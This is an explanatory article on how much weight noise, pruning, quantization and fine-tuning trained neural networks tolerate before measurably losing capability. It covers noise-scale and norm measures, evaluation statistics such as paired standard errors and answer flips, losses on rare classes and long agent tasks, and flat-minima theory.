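# How much weight noise and modification trained networks tolerate before losing capability

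## Copies, weights and the size of a change

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a separate factor, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A network has a very large number of these factors, called weights or parameters, and nearly everything it can do depends on their values. People write the code that does the multiplying, but an automatic process called training sets the weights.

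Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which the weights are arranged in large rectangular grids, or matrices. Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) analyzed the weights of several such models in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*. LLaMA 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with about a billion weights, has 16 layers with seven main matrices each, or 112 in total. In each layer, four of these matrices are used for attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier words, and three belong to a block that processes each word's representation separately.

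Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the fragment of text that actually came next. Starting from random weights, the training program calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times on new examples. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually shorter and on narrower material such as maths problems or answered questions.

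### Why anyone would want copies that differ

The weights of a trained network are numbers in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy the network exactly. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts this with a computer that learns by exploiting the quirks of its own analog hardware. What that computer learned is lost when its hardware fails, and it can be passed on only by slowly training another machine to mimic the first one's outputs. Thousands of digital copies can each train on a different dataset and then pool what they learned by averaging their weights.

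However, identical copies share their faults. If three reviewers each miss one bad contract in ten and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same contract one time in a thousand. Three exact copies of one network with the same error rate, given the same contract and run without randomness, will all miss it one time in ten. Language models often choose words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently, but they draw on the same probabilities and share any systematic blind spot.

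Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing it in 2021, when they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which every institution uses the same model, so their errors are perfectly correlated and having many decision-makers no longer helps. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of similar AI agents can also react in the same way to the same information and pass errors on to one another, which weakens any safety design that relies on its parts failing at different times.

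It is far from obvious that slightly altered copies of one network would differ enough to help. The same paper reports that even language models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. However, work summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* has found that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so models can differ without losing accuracy. This finding does not establish whether such alternatives lie close to any particular trained network.

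Call the trained network from which the copies come the template. The question is then how large a change a copy can undergo before it measurably loses the skills that made the template worth copying. The changes, or perturbations, that researchers have tried come in several kinds:

- Random noise adds a small random number to every weight.
- A targeted change moves the weights in a direction that someone has searched for, often the most harmful one available.
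- Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero, or cuts out whole parts of the network.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it.
- Fine-tuning moves the weights by further training.

To compare these, one needs a common ruler, and the literature uses three.

### Noise scale, length and relative size

The noise scale, written σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the random number added to each weight. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, give the usual recipe:

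θ′ = θ + σ · ε(s)

Here θ is the template's list of weights, θ′ is the altered copy, and ε(s) is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The seed s starts the random number generator. The same seed always yields the same noise, so anyone with the template can rebuild an altered copy from the seed and σ, which take up only a few bytes. Gan and Isola set σ to 0.005 in their main measurements, so about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.005 in either direction.

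Noise scale describes what happens to one weight. The length of a perturbation describes the change as a whole: treat the list of changes as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, and measure the arrow with Pythagoras's theorem, by squaring every entry, summing, and taking the root. For random noise on d weights, each squared entry averages σ², the sum comes to about d · σ², and so

length ≈ σ · √d

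With billions of weights, the approximation is extremely accurate. The length varies between draws by only about 0.7σ, regardless of the number of weights.

Relative size is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the weight list itself. The second length equals the root-mean-square weight (square all the weights, average, take the root) times √d. The two factors of √d cancel:

relative size ≈ σ / (root-mean-square weight)

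Trained weights centre on zero, so in practice their root-mean-square is the same as their standard deviation. Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, examined nine large models for text, images or both, and found that the average weight was within 0.00001 of zero and the distribution was very close to a bell curve.

Adding noise with σ = 0.003 to a model with 7 billion weights produces a change of size 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate 250.99 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and use it as the radius within which they expect the model to keep its abilities. The relative size of the change is σ divided by the root-mean-square weight. If that weight is 0.02, an assumed value, not a measurement of this model, the relative size is 0.003 / 0.02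 = 0.15, and if it is 0.01, the relative size is 0.30.

A change of 0.15 turns the copy's weight vector about 8.5 degrees away from the template's, because random noise in so many dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to the weights. If the weights follow a single bell curve, nearly 5% of them change sign, or about 330 million in this model. It is a little surprising that a network could still work after such a change.

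Noise is also a large change compared with fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between several pairs of related models with about 7 billion weights each. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those distances, using 7 billion weights and the assumed 0.02.

| Change | Length | Noise scale of equal length | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca (a set of instructions with answers), small steps | 0.25 | 0.000003 | 0.00015 |
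| The same, with steps about three times larger | 3.14 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its official 1M version | 152 | 0.0018 | 0.09 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 251 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version distilled from DeepSeek | 359 | 0.0043 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 | 0.022 | 1.1 |

The noise moves the weights about eighty times as far as the longer Alpaca run does. The last row compares two separately pretrained models. If the weights are the assumed size, the distance between these models is greater than the norm of the template's weight vector.

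Pruning can be measured the same way, since setting a weight to zero amounts to adding its negative. Deleting a random half of the weights is a change of relative size about 0.71. Deleting the half with the smallest magnitudes is a change of only about 0.27 if the weights are normally distributed, because small weights contribute little to the sum of squares.

At a fixed noise scale, the length of the noise grows with the number of weights. Gan and Isola used σ = 0.005 on models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, so the length went from about 112 to about 894. A finding that larger models withstand "the same noise" therefore refers to the noise scale, and measured by length, the larger models withstand a bigger change. A study that reports only a length, without the number of weights, is hard to compare with others.

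These measures give the size of a change but not its direction. Two changes of length 251 can differ greatly in how much harm they do, so Chen and colleagues compared random noise with the most damaging change they could find of the same length.

### Why one noise scale can be small for one layer and large for another

The worked example used one typical weight for the whole network, but typical weight size varies between layers. *All-in-One* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, reports the root-mean-square weight of each layer. The largest value was 3.9 times the smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3 times in Qwen2.5-7B, 2.3 times in Phi-4-mini and 2.0 times in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. If the smallest value in Qwen2.5-7B were 0.01, the largest would be 0.033, and noise with σ = 0.003 would be 30% of the smallest value and 9% of the largest.

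The spread of weights also differs between kinds of matrix. In the Qwen2 model that Ye and colleagues plotted, the "key" matrices, one of the four kinds of attention matrix, had a much wider spread than the rest, while in LLaMA3 the spreads were closer together. They also found that the query weights of the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3 were bunched more tightly around zero than those of its smaller relatives. If that held across all its matrices, a fixed σ would be a larger relative change for the larger model. However, they drew the curves from samples of only 2,000 weights.

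The differences come partly from how the weights are set before training. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022) describes a common scheme for image-recognition networks, whose weights come in small blocks called filters. The starting weights are drawn uniformly from the range between −1/√n and +1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the filter. A filter with 576 inputs therefore starts with a root-mean-square weight of about 0.024, and one with 4,608 inputs starts with about 0.0085. Noise with σ = 0.003 is 12% of the typical starting weight in the first filter and 35% in the second. Training then widens the differences, as some filters receive larger corrections and grow while others shrink under weight decay, a routine technique that pushes weights towards zero.

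Why should size relative to the layer matter so much? *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) puts the basic point simply: a change of one unit does very little to weights that are much larger than one, and may be catastrophic for weights that are much smaller. The argument can be made exact for networks that contain normalization, a step that rescales a layer's output to a standard size. If the output is going to be rescaled anyway, multiplying the whole weight matrix W by some positive number c makes no difference to the loss L:

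L(cW) = L(W)

Now add noise E to the enlarged matrix. Since cW + E = c(W + E/c), it follows that

L(cW + E) = L(W + E/c)

If a matrix is made ten times larger without changing the network's behavior, noise of size σ on the larger matrix does exactly as much harm as noise of size σ/10 on the original. The rescaled network therefore appears ten times more tolerant if only σ is measured. Dividing σ by the size of the weights removes this difference.

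The equality is only approximate for real transformers. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists what breaks it: the constants called biases, weight decay during training, the connections that carry a signal around a layer, and the last layer, which has no normalization after it. These networks are still nearly insensitive to scale, so relative size is a good but imperfect correction.

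One remedy is to set the size of the noise separately for each part of the network. The 2017 paper scales its random directions filter by filter before plotting the loss, and *All-in-One* chooses a separate magnitude for each weight matrix. Rounding has a similar effect because, as *All-in-One* notes, rounding error grows with the size of the weights being rounded. Chen and colleagues and Gan and Isola instead apply one σ to the entire network. Their noise is therefore largest, relative to the weights, in the matrices with the smallest weights. Damage to those matrices may make the network fail even when the noise is modest relative to the network's weights as a whole.

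Even a percentage change needs a stated reference size. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances alter the course of training, a perturbation of 0.01 means about 1% of the size of the network's weights at initialization, when they were random. If the weights have since tripled in size, the same perturbation is about a third of a percent of their current size.

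## What counts as losing a capability

A capability is success at some kind of task, and a test score estimates it from a sample of those tasks. Whether a modified network has measurably lost a capability therefore depends partly on the test. A short test misses small losses, and an average score can hide a large loss on a small subset of the tasks. A loss too small to notice on single questions can also cause failure on a long task.

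Suppose a template answers 80% of some kind of question correctly, and someone tests it on 1,000 of them. The score will not be exactly 80%, since a different 1,000 questions would have included a few more easy ones or a few more hard ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply and gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

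standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

Suppose the template scores 80% and a copy scores 78%, each on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points. If the copy were exactly as good as the template, a gap of at least 2 points in either direction would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

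The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power. To detect a drop of d with 80% power, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time, each network must answer about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. For a drop of 2 points from 80%, n is roughly 6,300. With only 1,000 questions each, the power is about 20%, so four such experiments in five would miss the loss. A 1-point drop needs four times as many questions, about 25,000.

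Published comparisons often fall short of this. *evalci (2026)*, which describes a software library for such calculations, re-analyzes a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, about five of every 100 altered copies that are truly as good as the template will show a "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

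### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above wastes information, because a template and its copy can answer the same questions. If both fail a hard question, that question adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which computes the standard error from the difference in score on each question.

Let b be the share of questions that the template gets right and the copy gets wrong, and c the share where the reverse happens. The drop in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

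√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Only the questions where the two disagree add noise. The table works this out for a true drop from 80% to 78%.

| Questions that change between right and wrong (b + c) | Standard error of the drop on 1,000 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (every change is a loss) | 0.4 points | 385 |
| 5% | 0.7 points | 970 |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 1,950 |
| 33% (the two networks' mistakes are unrelated) | 1.8 points | 6,500 |

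So the closer a copy stays to its template, the easier it is to measure what it has lost.

Language models choose words partly at random, which adds another kind of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals (2025)* reports that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces it. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

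Related questions make a test look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A copy that shows no significant drop may still have lost skills, because a small enough test will miss almost any loss. To guard against this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* compares two samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to measure how large a gap arises by chance. It also fixes in advance how small a difference counts as no difference.

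The same procedure can define "measurably degrades". The evaluator chooses a test and a tolerable loss beforehand, say 2 points, and calculates a 95% interval for the drop in score. The copy has measurably degraded if the whole interval is above zero, and it has kept the skill to within the tolerance if the whole interval is below 2 points. Both can be true when a loss is real but tiny. If neither is true, the test was too small. When a copy scores the same as its template on the same 1,000 questions, with 5% of answers changing, the paired interval is about ±1.4 points, which is narrow enough to show that the copy is within the tolerance. Testing them on two separate sets of 1,000 questions gives ±3.5 points, which is too wide to show this.

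### Answers that change while the average stays the same

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies quantized by six methods. On seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the copies' accuracy stayed within 2 points of the originals'. However, up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which Dutta and colleagues call flips. Only one of the six methods, a conservative 8-bit one, produced a negligible number of flips.

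Harder tests had more flips. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, 12–30% of answers flipped under one family of methods, compared with 2–4% on trivia questions. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

Gains nearly balance losses, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because a model's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and small disturbances change those answers first. The margin is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit copy of this model changed 5.0% of the answers that had been right and 13.2% of those that had been wrong.

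By a rough calculation, if the original scored 65% (an assumed figure), the copy would lose about 3.3 points from right answers that became wrong. It would also change wrong answers on 4.6% of the questions, and if a third to a half of the new answers were right, it would regain 1.5 to 2.3 points. The net loss would be one to two points, which is usually too small to detect with a test of ordinary size.

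Dutta and colleagues argued that flips are a sign of damage that accuracy doesn't show. Their evidence came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. The original 70-billion-weight model scored 7.43, and its compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. These scores give the argument some support, but they come from only 80 conversations and one automated judge, and several compressed copies of the smaller models scored higher than their originals.

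Work from 2026 has confirmed that flips are common but weakened the idea that counting them measures the damage. The broadest test, in Almeida Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), used 802 copies of 19 open models, altered in nine ways that included several forms of rounding and pruning as well as random noise. Almeida Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and checked at every position whether both ranked the same next token (word fragment) first. This test is stricter than Dutta's because it counts every changed choice, not only those that alter a right answer.

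The share of changed choices almost equalled the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The kind of alteration made little difference, so random noise and rounding that move a model's probabilities equally far change about equally many of its choices.

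Modifications that change a model's outputs equally can affect its accuracy differently. In one comparison, two pruning methods moved the probabilities of Google's Gemma-3-4B equally far and changed nearly the same share of its choices. One method lowered the model's accuracy on a test by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Counting changed choices therefore measures how far a model has moved from the original, and only a test of the skill itself can show whether the model has lost it.

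*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) also reports hidden changes, but appears to overstate them. The paper tests copies of four models rounded to between 8 and 2 bits and counts the questions that both original and copy got right. For one Mistral-7B copy, this share was 68.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and the paper concludes that the other 31.8% of decisions flipped. But that 31.8% includes questions that both got wrong. Given the reported accuracies of 80.8% for the original and 71% for the copy, about 15% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Even this may overstate the effect of rounding, because scores fell sharply between the original and the 8-bit copy and then barely changed down to 4 bits. That pattern suggests that something besides rounding differed between the tests of the original and the copies.

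Flips matter only above some baseline number, because changes that nobody regards as alterations also cause them. *Chinese Decision (2026)* compares 8-bit copies of small language models that pick among given answers with their originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, while between 948 and 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went the other way. Rounding to 8 bits changed the model's top choice in 0.81–1.08% of cases. But merging an adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, into the main weights also changed the top choice in 0.45–0.68% of cases, even though the merged and unmerged models are mathematically the same. *Sirius-Tiamat (2026)* cites a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that subtracts the flips that a change of software, a restart or a different grouping of inputs would have caused anyway.

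A modified copy's scores can also shift without changing its answers. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tested a model that answers questions about pictures. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, but the yes/no scores behind the answers could shift towards those the model gives when an average image replaces the real one. The rounded copy may therefore rely less on the picture while mostly giving the same answers.

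Every flip is a defect to a company that wants a cheaper version of the same model. But flips at constant accuracy are part of the aim when someone wants copies that do not share the original's blind spots, provided that different copies make errors on different inputs.

### Losses concentrated on unusual examples

An average can also stay nearly level while most of the loss is in a few kinds of task. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for this in image-recognition networks. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy.

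| Alteration | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 16-bit storage | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit storage (most aggressive version) | 76.46% | 119 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 classes would appear in the last column by chance, so the counts of 58 and 68 are barely evidence of a real effect. The count clearly grows after that. At 50% pruning, 170 classes shifted, though the average fell by only 0.8 points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

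Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images. Even the unpruned networks got only 39.8% of them right, compared with 76.8% of all images. In a separate study, 85 people judged that 44% of these images required telling apart very similar things, such as two species of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the apparent forgetting is therefore disagreement about images with no single correct answer.

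The pruning experiments are limited evidence about altered copies of a particular template, because Hooker and colleagues pruned during training and started each network from new random weights. They did round weights after training, and the damage from rounding was much less uneven than the damage from pruning.

Language models provide similar but less direct evidence. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using different numbers of bits for different parts of its vocabulary. Cutting the rarer tokens to 1 bit and using the saved bits elsewhere brought the compressed model closer to the original on most text, but moved it further away on text with rare tokens, such as multilingual text. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) proposes a separate correction for rounding error in each of eight non-English languages.

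Rare skills are also the ones that ordinary tests cover worst. Suppose 10 questions out of 1,000 need an unusual skill and the template gets 8 of them right. A copy that has lost the skill completely scores only 0.8 percentage points lower, which is about one standard error even in a paired comparison in which 5% of answers flip. A separate test of 10 such questions would expose the loss, but only if someone thought to test for that skill.

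### Small losses over long tasks

Much of what people now want from language models takes many steps. A model acting as an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, and each action depends on the ones before it. If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

A template that gets each step right with probability 0.999 completes a 500-step task 61% of the time, while a copy with probability 0.998 completes it 37% of the time. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 23,500 steps per network if each step were tested separately, or about 65 complete tasks per network, where the gap is 24 points.

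Real agents can notice and repair mistakes. If they repair half of them, the two success rates rise to 78% and 61%, and the gap narrows. But recovery may be uncommon. *Beyond the Leaderboard (2026)*, a review of how agents fail, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result deep into a task can seldom detect the error and go back.

The assumption of a constant p is also doubtful. *How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* tested nine models on tasks of 2 to 16 steps. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 4 steps and about one time in eight at 16. A constant p that gives one in eight at 16 steps would give only 59% at 4, so mistakes became more frequent as the task went on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage? (2026)* found equally steep falls in two models from 2025. One of them, GPT-5-mini, fell from 93% success on its shortest tasks to 7% on its longest.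 The models in both papers were unaltered, so these results do not show whether an altered copy declines faster.

Few studies have measured altered copies on long tasks, and the clearest numbers come from Kim's work on compressed models. Kim cites results from the software company Unsloth on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks on which an agent makes about 150 tool calls on average. In those results, one 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. The same copy scored 96.9% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the original's 97.7%, so a mathematics test alone would have shown almost no loss.

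A small drop in per-step reliability can cause a large drop in task success. The original network solved about 40% of the DeepSWE tasks and the copy about 26%. If solving a task required 150 independent steps to all succeed, each with the same probability, those rates would correspond to 99.4% and 99.1% success per step.

A better compression method removed most of the gap. Kim used text that the original model had written while working as an agent to choose how to round the weights. The copies at 3.0 and 2.5 bits per weight solved 47 and 46 tasks, against 44 for the original, and the copy at 2.0 bits solved 33. The loss at 3 bits therefore came from the rounding method as well as the amount of rounding.

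These results come from one model and one attempt per task, and the paired standard errors are 3.2 to 3.6 points. For the 2.5-bit copy, the 95% interval for the change in average DeepSWE score runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 9. By the definition above, the copy has no measurable loss, but these results don't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

The measured loss depends on the choice of score, even within one set of runs. DeepSWE can be graded by the share of each task's new tests that pass, or by whether every test passes. Graded by the share of tests passed, the score fell from 83.0% to 75.7% for the 2.0-bit copy, a relative fall of 9%. When every test had to pass, which is closer to what a user needs, the copy solved a quarter fewer tasks.

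*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not (2026)* tested three much smaller models at six levels of precision on tool-use tasks with instructions in Polish. All three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, but they failed in different ways. The paper's main suite has 67 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. With that much error, the suite can detect a collapse but not a slow decline before it.

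## Flat minima and what they predict

Testing every altered copy on thousands of questions takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict how much change a template can bear by examining the template alone. The loss near the trained weights is a natural thing to examine. Training usually ends close to a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply.

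A network at a flat minimum tolerates small amounts of weight noise almost by definition. Most research on flat minima has instead focused on whether such networks do better on examples outside their training data, an ability called generalization.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error barely changes. Weights in such a region can be specified with less precision. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If the network works as long as the weight is within 0.1 of its trained value, three or four binary digits are enough to write the weight down. If it must be within 0.001, it takes about ten. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and by the principle of minimum description length, a model with a shorter description that fits the data equally well is more likely to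 predict new data correctly.

Their training method gave each weight an allowance, the furthest it could move without changing the outputs much while the other weights moved within their own allowances. It then minimized the error and the number of bits together. In one experiment, networks with 20 hidden units learned to sort points into two classes from 200 noisy examples. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks with ordinary training had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, compared with 0 to 0.25 points for ten trained for flatness. Training for flatness had effectively switched off all but one hidden unit, and the task needed only one.

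Two decades later, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to much larger networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Each training step estimates the slope of the loss from a batch of examples, and practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss a network could reach if each weight w moved by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1), and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

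| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech sounds | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 80.0% / 77.3% | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, the same 10 classes | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, 100 classes | 49.6% / 46.5% | 30 / 259 |
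| Deep convolutional, 100 classes | 63.1% / 57.8% | 13 / 422 |

A sharpness of 925 means that the loss rose by more than 9. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so a change of roughly 0.001 per weight was enough to raise that network's loss far above the level of guessing. The same search raised the loss of the network trained with small batches by about 0.09.

The large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate than the small-batch ones in all six cases, but the difference in sharpness was a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On handwritten digits, the large-batch network was about 170 times as sharp and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while the deep network with 100 classes was 33 times as sharp and lost more than 5 points. Later work suggested a simpler cause for the accuracy gap, which is that larger batches mean fewer weight updates in the same number of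 passes through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) discusses the gap in these terms, and *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the whole gap.

Keskar and colleagues also found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and was fairly flat in the rest. As a result, random and targeted changes to the weights do very different amounts of harm.

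### Estimating the rise in loss

Let δ be the list of changes to the weights, one entry δᵢ per weight. For small changes, the loss is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is how fast that slope changes as weight j moves. The matrix of all the Hᵢⱼ is called the Hessian, and its diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ are the curvatures along the individual weights. At a minimum every slope is zero, so only the last term remains.

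If δ is random noise with scale σ, the product δᵢδⱼ averages zero for two different weights, because their noise is independent, and averages σ² when i and j are the same weight. Only the diagonal survives:

average rise ≈ ½ σ² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …) = ½ σ² tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries.

To find the worst change, one can turn the axes of weight space. Any Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are weights, along which the loss curves independently. Call the curvatures along them λ₁, λ₂ and so on; they also add up to the trace. A change that goes a distance cₖ along direction k raises the loss by ½ Σ λₖcₖ². If the total length ρ is fixed, the rise is greatest when the whole change goes along the most curved direction:

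worst rise ≈ ½ ρ² λ_max

Random noise of length ρ on d weights has variance σ² = ρ²/d per weight, so it raises the loss on average by ½ρ² times the mean curvature. The worst change of the same length raises the loss by ½ρ² times the largest curvature, λ_max, which is λ_max / (mean curvature) times as much.

If a network has a million weights, and 100 directions have curvature 10 while all the others have 0.001, the trace is 100 × 10 + 999,900 × 0.001, or about 2,000, and the mean curvature is 0.002. Noise with σ = 0.001 has length 1 and raises the loss by ½ × 0.000001 × 2,000 = 0.001. The worst change of length 1 raises it by ½ × 10 = 5, or 5,000 times as much. A change in the worst direction would raise the loss as much as the noise does if it were about 70 times shorter.

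The noise does so little because it spreads its length evenly over all million directions, so only a ten-thousandth of its squared length falls in the 100 sharp ones. Those 100 directions still account for half of the rise in training loss. The rise also varies little between random draws, with a standard deviation of about 7% of its average in this example. Training loss should therefore rise by about the same amount in every noisy copy of such a template, although the copies may get worse on different inputs.

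Both formulas assume the network is at a minimum, but large networks often stop training before they reach one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that this doesn't affect the noise estimate, because the gradient term averages to zero. It does affect the worst-case estimate, because when the gradient isn't zero, the most harmful change, if small enough, goes straight uphill and raises the loss by about ρ times the gradient's norm. Neither formula is reliable for large changes, and the measured loss surfaces of language models, which have flat-bottomed basins, do depart from what the formulas predict.

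### Two layers that trade places

Two networks that compute the same function can have different curvatures, because curvature depends on how the weights are parameterized. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues based their objection to flatness on this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017).

Many networks use a unit called a rectifier, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input becomes ten times larger, so does its output. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of rectifiers by 10 and dividing all the weights coming out by 10 therefore leaves the network's answer to every input unchanged.

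The smallest example has one rectifier, with an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂. For positive inputs and a positive w₁, the network's output is w₁w₂ times the input. Suppose the correct output equals the input, and the loss is the squared error for an input of 1, (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same function.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
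|---|---|---|
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curvatures of the loss in the two independent directions | 4 and 0 | 200 and 0 |
| Average rise in loss from noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Output after adding 0.1 to both weights | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Output after increasing both weights by 10% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

By the usual measures, the second version is fifty times as sharp as the first, yet it generalizes equally well because it computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a rectifier network with some curvature, there is another minimum that computes the same function and is as sharp as one likes. The original definition of flatness, the volume of the region with nearly constant error, instead makes every minimum infinitely flat. In the example, all pairs of weights whose product is between 0.9 and 1.1 have a loss below 0.01. These pairs form a strip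 that narrows as w₁ increases but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that the same happens in rectifier networks generally.

This is a serious problem for claims about generalization, but it is useful to someone who wants to add noise to copies of a network, because the (10, 0.1) network does suffer more from noise with σ = 0.1. Converting it to (1, 1) would cut the damage by a factor of fifty without changing any of its answers. Transformers can be rescaled in a similar way. In the standard form of attention, the query and key matrices only matter through their product, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note, so one can grow while the other shrinks. A template's tolerance to a single noise scale therefore depends partly on how training happened to distribute weight sizes across its layers.

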